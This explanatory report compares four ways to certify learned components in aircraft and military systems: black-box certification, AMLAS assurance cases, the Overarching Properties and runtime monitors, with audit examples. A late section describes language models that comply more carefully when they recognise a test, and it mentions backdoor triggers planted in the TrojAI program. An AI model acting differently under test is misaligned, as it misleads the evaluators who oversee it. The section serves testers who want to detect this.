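The X-62A team could replace its AI agents within hours because a conventional safety system limited what any agent could make the aircraft do. Engineers could verify that system without understanding the agents. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, and it is one of four main proposals for accepting a model when nobody can read its weights as a design. Of the other three, black-box certification relies on the measured performance of the finished model, and an assurance case combines test results with evidence about data and development. The last, the Overarching Properties, is a set of three broad claims about a product that its developer must support with evidence.

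| Proposal | Evidence it requires | Audit finding it would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box certification | The finished model, a withheld certification dataset and an estimated failure probability | The code implements each requirement and contains nothing extra |
| Assurance case | An argument backed by data records, training logs, independent tests and integration tests | The design explains why the item meets its specification |
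| Overarching Properties | Evidence of intent, correctness and innocuity | Every part of the item traces to a requirement |
| Runtime assurance | Conventional verification of a monitor, a backup and the switch between them | The item cannot itself produce a dangerous output |

### Black-box certification

Durand and colleagues, who built the runway detector for a cargo aircraft, argue for certifying the model without inspecting its internal workings. They say that network architectures are too numerous and change too quickly for certifiers to study each one, and that allowing only models people can interpret would sacrifice the safety improvements that machine learning offers. They compare their approach to hardware qualification, in which testers measure how a finished part performs. An applicant would need traceable records of only the model itself (its architecture, settings and weights)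 and the certification dataset. Two of the three authors worked for Xwing, the company developing the aircraft, which would have to supply less evidence under this approach.

The applicant first lists the conditions in which the model will operate and how often each occurs. A safety analysis then sets the permitted failure probability, which for the runway detector was one in 10,000 approaches. A separate team holds the certification dataset and keeps all images from one landing on the same side of the split.

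To estimate the failure probability, the engineers use a search method called Bayesian safety validation. A program runs the detector on a few simulated approaches and fits a simpler statistical model to the results. It uses the statistical model to choose which approaches to simulate next, so as to find the boundary between success and failure. It then adds up how often the aircraft would meet conditions in which the detector fails. For example, if the detector failed only beyond 3.5 nautical miles, and 0.6% of its use took place beyond that range, the estimate would be 0.6%.

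In the published example, Durand and colleagues stopped the search after 33 rounds and got an estimate of 0.58%, or 58 times the limit. They stopped there to illustrate the remedies, such as using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. The example therefore demonstrates the procedure but gives no evidence that the detector met its requirement. The company was using this work to supplement the FAA's certification process, so the procedure has not been tried as a complete replacement.

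The certification dataset, with 3,488 images from nine flights, was too small to settle the matter alone. Even if every image were an independent trial and the detector made no mistakes, the result would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less than once in about 1,160 images. The rest of the evidence has to come from simulation. In the example, the simulated approaches varied only in distance and glide slope, to keep the results easy to plot, so the search couldn't find failures caused by other conditions, such as snow on the runway. An auditor should therefore ask which conditions the search varied and how the engineers checked the simulator against real flights.

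### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers start with a general claim, such as "the detector is good enough to advise an operator in these 12 conditions", and divide it into smaller claims until someone can check each one against evidence.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for assuring the safety of learned components. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with an argument that the evidence from that stage is sufficient. Developers must verify every safety requirement at least once and log how they kept the verification data away from the people who trained the model. They must also check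 during operation that their main assumptions still hold. If they assumed daylight, for instance, the system could measure the light level and hand control to a person when it gets too dark.

For the vehicle detector, the evidence for the claim about wooded terrain on winter nights would be the 189 vehicles found in 200 passes. The claim would also need supporting claims that the labels are right, that the 200 passes represent expected use, and that the aircraft carries the file the testers ran.

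Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such cases for Dstl, the British defense ministry's research laboratory. The templates call for a record of "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a second test in which the detector finds only 85% of vehicles. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for the claim without contradicting it, as when all 200 passes took place at one airfield. An FCA auditor could turn each unanswered defeater into an action item.

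The most detailed public trial of AMLAS applied it to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a car simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the whole case, with 34 pieces of evidence, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believed this was the first comprehensive use of the method by people other than its creators, and found that even a very simple set of operating conditions led to a large case.

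SMIRK's detector failed one of its requirements until the team added an input guard, an autoencoder network that learns to compress and rebuild familiar images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the system rejects any image with a large rebuilding error. The table gives results on images the developers had not used in training.

| Measure, as a share of images in range | Requirement | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
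|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms within 80 meters | No more than 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 meters | No more than 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Pedestrians found within 80 meters | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |

The guard brought false alarms within the limit, but the detector then missed about 18 times as many nearby pedestrians. The system still met every requirement, so someone who read only the pass marks would see just an improvement. Across all distances, the number of men missed rose from 54 to 2,600, and the number of women missed rose from 74 to 87. Men accounted for 92% of the additional misses.

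The false-alarm rate also depends on which images the team counted. Within 80 meters, only about 5,880 of the 158,066 images had no pedestrian. Roughly half of the detector's 330 false alarms came from pyramids, so without the guard, the detector reacted to nearly 3% of the images with no pedestrian. The guard rejected all the pyramids, but a street contains dogs, signs and mailboxes instead. Borg and colleagues list among their main lessons that simulated images are especially weak as examples of what the detector should ignore.

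In the complete simulated system, the brakes engaged in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and prevented a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 meters from the car.

Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi (2025), in *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, report that AMLAS has since been used beyond this demonstration, in healthcare, automotive and aerospace, and has supported defense guidance. The original method focuses on supervised models that finish learning before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn from rewards, using a delivery vehicle as its example, but leaves a trial with a physical robot to future work.

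When something goes wrong, an assurance case is more useful than black-box certification because the data and training records may help to find the cause. But a long and tidy argument can rest on a bad assumption. AMLAS, for example, takes the requirements from the wider system's safety analysis as correct. An auditor can at least see that assumption in the argument and know to ask for the analysis.

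### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit. Each property corresponds to a question about the product:

- **Intent:** does the specified behavior correctly and completely express what the users want?
- **Correctness:** does the product behave as specified in the conditions it is likely to meet?
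- **Innocuity:** is any part of the product that the specification doesn't require free of unacceptable effects?

Innocuity concerns the orphans in a trace matrix, the parts of the software that trace to no requirement. In the battery-warning program, an engineer could find the two lines that silence the alarm during maintenance and show that they can never run in flight. Nobody can divide a trained network into required and surplus parts this way.

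*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a different test. The developer lists every way the network could contribute to a hazard, including a wrong answer to an ordinary image. A requirement must then address each item, either in the network's software or in the equipment that receives its output.

The FAA sponsored this work, but the report is not FAA policy. The team had already tried its arguments on a system whose failure would have only minor effects. For the 2026 report, it invented a system whose failure could be catastrophic, one that keeps an aircraft on the runway's center line after touchdown. Three cameras feed three networks, and the flight management computer must announce a failure if all three disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

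An auditor could find two gaps in that rule. First, the distance an aircraft travels in 10 cycles depends on how long each cycle lasts. At 50 meters a second, it rolls 500 meters if each cycle lasts a second, but only 25 meters if the computer runs 20 cycles a second. Second, the rule covers only disagreement, so three networks that share a weakness at night could agree on the wrong position without triggering it. Paul and colleagues present the redundancy only as a simple illustration, and a better rule could close both gaps. But the innocuity argument works only if the list of hazards is complete, and they acknowledge this is hard to prove.

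Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, applied the properties to working hardware. Their system, ADIMA, identifies which colored light is connected to an aircraft computer by measuring the light's voltage at different currents. They tried to build the argument for emergency lighting, which needs the highest level of assurance. Several defeaters remained and left the argument incomplete, but the attempt was useful because it exposed them. They had no accepted way to confirm that their list of operating conditions was complete, to measure whether they had tested enough, or to know whether they had found every source of unintended behavior.

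### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance relies on a monitor that detects when the aircraft is approaching danger and a backup that can prevent it, so engineers don't need to predict everything a model might do.

Suppose a learned program steers the small reconnaissance aircraft, which must never go below 100 meters. The program can command a descent of up to 10 meters a second. The monitor needs one second to switch to the backup, during which the aircraft can fall 10 meters. The backup slows the descent by 5 meters a second every second, so the aircraft can fall another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters before it levels off. The monitor must therefore start the switch at 120 meters or higher. An auditor can read that figure in the design, find it in the code and test the aircraft at 121 and 119 meters. The conventional FCA and PCA work for the monitor because people wrote its rule.

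Bloomfield and colleagues' monitor template includes recovery actions and guards for the environment, the system's health and the system's behavior. The altitude rule is a behavior guard. An environment guard on the vehicle detector's aircraft could measure the light, and a health guard could check that the camera still delivers 30 frames a second.

The X-62A's safety trips are the best-known flight trial of behavior limits. Input guards, such as the one in SMIRK, are harder to verify when they are also learned networks, because the program then has two models that nobody can inspect. Advocates of black-box certification also depend on monitors. In Durand and colleagues' design, other software checks the detected runway against the expected geometry and GPS position estimates before the aircraft uses the detection.

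A guard also changes the item under audit. On winter nights in wooded terrain, the vehicle detector missed 11 of 200 vehicles, and the test plan allows 14 misses. If a new input guard rejected 3% of the 189 passes in which the detector had succeeded, the system would miss about 17 vehicles and fail the FCA that the detector passed without the guard. The testers therefore need to run the complete system.

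### Whether results carry over to untested conditions

Paul and colleagues test this directly. They report results for small networks that other researchers had trained on simulated images from one runway in different light. The figures combine the squared errors in position and heading, so lower is better.

| Training images | Tested in the afternoon | Tested under overcast skies | Tested at night |
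|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The afternoon network worked equally well under overcast skies, which were absent from its training data. At night its error was 21 times as large. An auditor who had seen only the afternoon and overcast scores would have had good reason to think the network could handle changes in light. Success in one new condition therefore doesn't justify a claim that a network will work in another.

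These networks are tiny, and their creators shrank each image to 8 by 16 pixels, so a larger model might generalize better. Training a network on all conditions also helped greatly. At night, that network outperformed the one trained only on night images, though its error was still more than four times its error in the afternoon.

A model may also be highly confident about inputs unlike those it was trained on. ADIMA's classifier made no mistakes on its training and validation data. It correctly classified 83.3% of lights that Luettig and colleagues had artificially aged. But it classified every motor they connected and every socket they left empty as a colored light, usually with 100% confidence. A rule that accepts only confident answers would have let most of these errors through.

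One reply is to add a separate guard to reject unfamiliar inputs. ADIMA's autoencoder correctly rejected the motors and empty sockets, but it accepted a different type of green light that behaved electrically like a blue one, and the classifier then confused the two. Such a guard measures how unusual an input is, so it can miss an unfamiliar object that resembles a familiar one.

Another reply is to ensure that the model never encounters anything new. Durand and colleagues trained their detector on every runway the aircraft was expected to use, including those at 65 airports, and call this "healthy" overfitting. This approach makes sense for a cargo airline with fixed routes, but a military program can't photograph every road where an enemy might park a truck.

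The vehicle detector's specification defines only day and night, which leaves an obvious gap at dusk. The program could add dusk as another operating condition and test 200 passes in each terrain and season. It could instead have the operator's screen show "detector not tested in this light" whenever the sun is between zero and six degrees below the horizon. Conventional software can calculate the sun's position, so auditors could inspect that rule.

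### Whether an adversary can find the gaps

The civil trials provide little evidence about deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues leave security out of their case. Paul and colleagues require training data that cover only "non-adversarial" variations, and Durand and colleagues consider attacks on the camera image unlikely at an airport. Those limits are reasonable for civil transport, but a military program that borrows the methods has to add the missing security tests.

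An enemy can change how often a system encounters the conditions it handles badly. Suppose the vehicle detector misses 5.5% of trucks overall but 80% of those under one pattern of camouflage net. If 1% of the trucks in the test carry that net, a test of 200 passes includes about two of them, too few to change the result much. If the enemy then puts the net on half of its trucks, the detector will miss about 42% of all trucks, even though the test accurately measured the miss rate for the original mix.

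Testers can answer this by searching for weaknesses themselves. If one net pattern in 1,000 defeats the detector, a random sample of 200 patterns has an 18% chance of including one, while a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance. A search guided by the results of earlier attempts, like the one Durand and colleagues use, may need far fewer. The test team should therefore have a copy of the detector, time to attack it and a budget for painting real nets. An enemy who captures an aircraft can keep searching for years, so the program also needs to retest the detector when a new kind of camouflage appears.

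Auditors can't find the weak pattern by inspecting the weights. Runtime assurance helps when the monitor doesn't depend on the attacked input. A camouflage net can't alter the altimeter reading used to enforce the 100-meter floor, but it might fool a monitor that examines the same camera image as the detector.

### Models that recognize a test

Behavioral evidence is also weaker if a model behaves differently during tests. Language model developers have reported cases where a model's written reasoning mentions that a task looks like a test. If the model also follows its instructions more carefully in those cases, the test overstates how well it will perform in use.

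Suppose a language model summarizes reconnaissance reports and must never invent a sighting. It complies 99% of the time when it recognizes a test and 90% otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of the test cases, it scores 97.2%. In daily use, where few reports look like tests, it complies only about 90% of the time. Adding more test cases of the same kind would make the 97.2% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the rate in daily use.

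Training can make a language model's behavior depend on a cue, as it did in the TrojAI program, where people planted triggers on purpose. The program therefore doesn't show how often ordinary training has a similar effect. The trials of AMLAS, black-box certification and the Overarching Properties used models that process images or electrical measurements, so they provide no evidence on this either.

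Testers can reduce the risk by making tests harder to recognize. They can mix test cases into ordinary work, use real reports instead of invented ones, and remove cues such as unusually neat wording. They should also run the same cases with and without those cues. If the score falls from 97% to 91% when realistic place names replace invented ones, the auditors should use the lower figure and keep looking for other cues. After deployment, program staff can check a random sample of the model's summaries against the original reports.

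The vehicle detector processes single video frames and has no instructions to follow, so it has much less opportunity to respond to being tested. It can still learn what a test range looks like. If the training and test images show the same four trucks beside the same numbered panels, the detector may do better there than anywhere else. Testing at sites the developers have never photographed addresses this more ordinary problem.

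### Applying the proposals to the vehicle detector

The table applies each proposal to questions from the detector's audits.

| Audit question | Black-box certification | Assurance case | Overarching Properties | Runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it find 90% of vehicles in each condition? | Answered, if the dataset covers all 12 | Answered by independent tests | Answered under correctness | Not answered |
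| Does the aircraft carry the tested file? | Answered, if the records include hashes | Partly, through integration tests | Partly, through tests on the flight computer | Not answered |
| Did the training images suit the task? | Not answered | Answered in the data stage | Answered under intent | Not answered |
| What happens at dusk? | Not answered without dusk tests | Partly, by monitoring the assumption about light | Partly, through an input filter | The monitor can warn the operator |
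| Does it do anything nobody asked for? | Not answered | Only for faults the team looked for | Only for hazards on the list | The monitor can limit effects that it can measure |
| What must the board repeat after retraining? | The performance tests | The tests and the affected arguments | The tests and the affected arguments | Tests of the complete system, but little work on an unchanged monitor |

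Black-box certification is closest to what an FCA of the detector already does, and it is the least expensive way to answer the performance question. A program office that trusts its contractor and has a good independent test set could reasonably start there. It should add the data records from an assurance case, because they are inexpensive to keep and would help engineers find the cause of a later failure. Requiring all 34 AMLAS artifacts may be excessive for a detector that only advises an operator.

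Runtime assurance contributes least to this item. A monitor can report darkness, blur or a frozen camera, but it can't report a missed truck unless it can find trucks that the detector can't. If it can, the program should use the monitor as the detector. If the same model later steers the aircraft, the altitude floor and similar limits become much more useful.

No column fully resolves the question about unrequested behavior. The Overarching Properties come closest because they at least require the developer to consider it. For the detector, the innocuity argument might list false alarms, so many boxes that they hide the video, and a crash of the flight computer. Conventional software could limit the effects of all three, but the argument would still not cover a strange rule about tarpaulins that nobody had thought to list.

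### Functions that should not go to a learned component

A stricter view is that some functions should stay out of learned components, however good the behavioral evidence looks. For example, engineers can write the formula for the battery warning in one line, and a trained network would make the audit harder without improving the warning.

The harder cases are functions whose failure would be catastrophic. Durand and colleagues keep some of these functions out of their model. Their illustrative safety analysis allows a wrong pitch angle at most once in a billion approaches, a rate that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate. They use the network only to detect the runway, where the limit is one in 10,000.

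The main objection to a ban is that the alternative may be worse. Paul and colleagues mention Helios Airways Flight 522, in 2005, as a case of pilot incapacitation in which an automatic landing system might be needed. Suppose pilots become incapacitated on one flight in 10 million, and a learned system fails in 1% of the landings it then attempts. It would fail on one flight in a billion and land 99 of every 100 aircraft that would otherwise crash. This argument is persuasive for an emergency backup if conventional software reliably keeps the system from taking over from a healthy pilot.

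The same comparison leads to a different conclusion for a model that selects targets and fires without a person's approval. The enemy can choose what the camera sees, no simple monitor can distinguish a military truck from a civilian one, and nobody can undo a mistake. A person could review each target instead, though this would be slower. On the present evidence, a program office has good grounds to exclude that function, and test scores from the 12 operating conditions would not be enough to change the decision.

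Auditors can inspect an exclusion of this kind. For example, the specification could require that output from the vehicle detector reach the weapon-release software only through an operator's approval. People write the software that connects the two, so at the PCA an auditor can read the interface documents, follow the data through the code and confirm that no other path exists.
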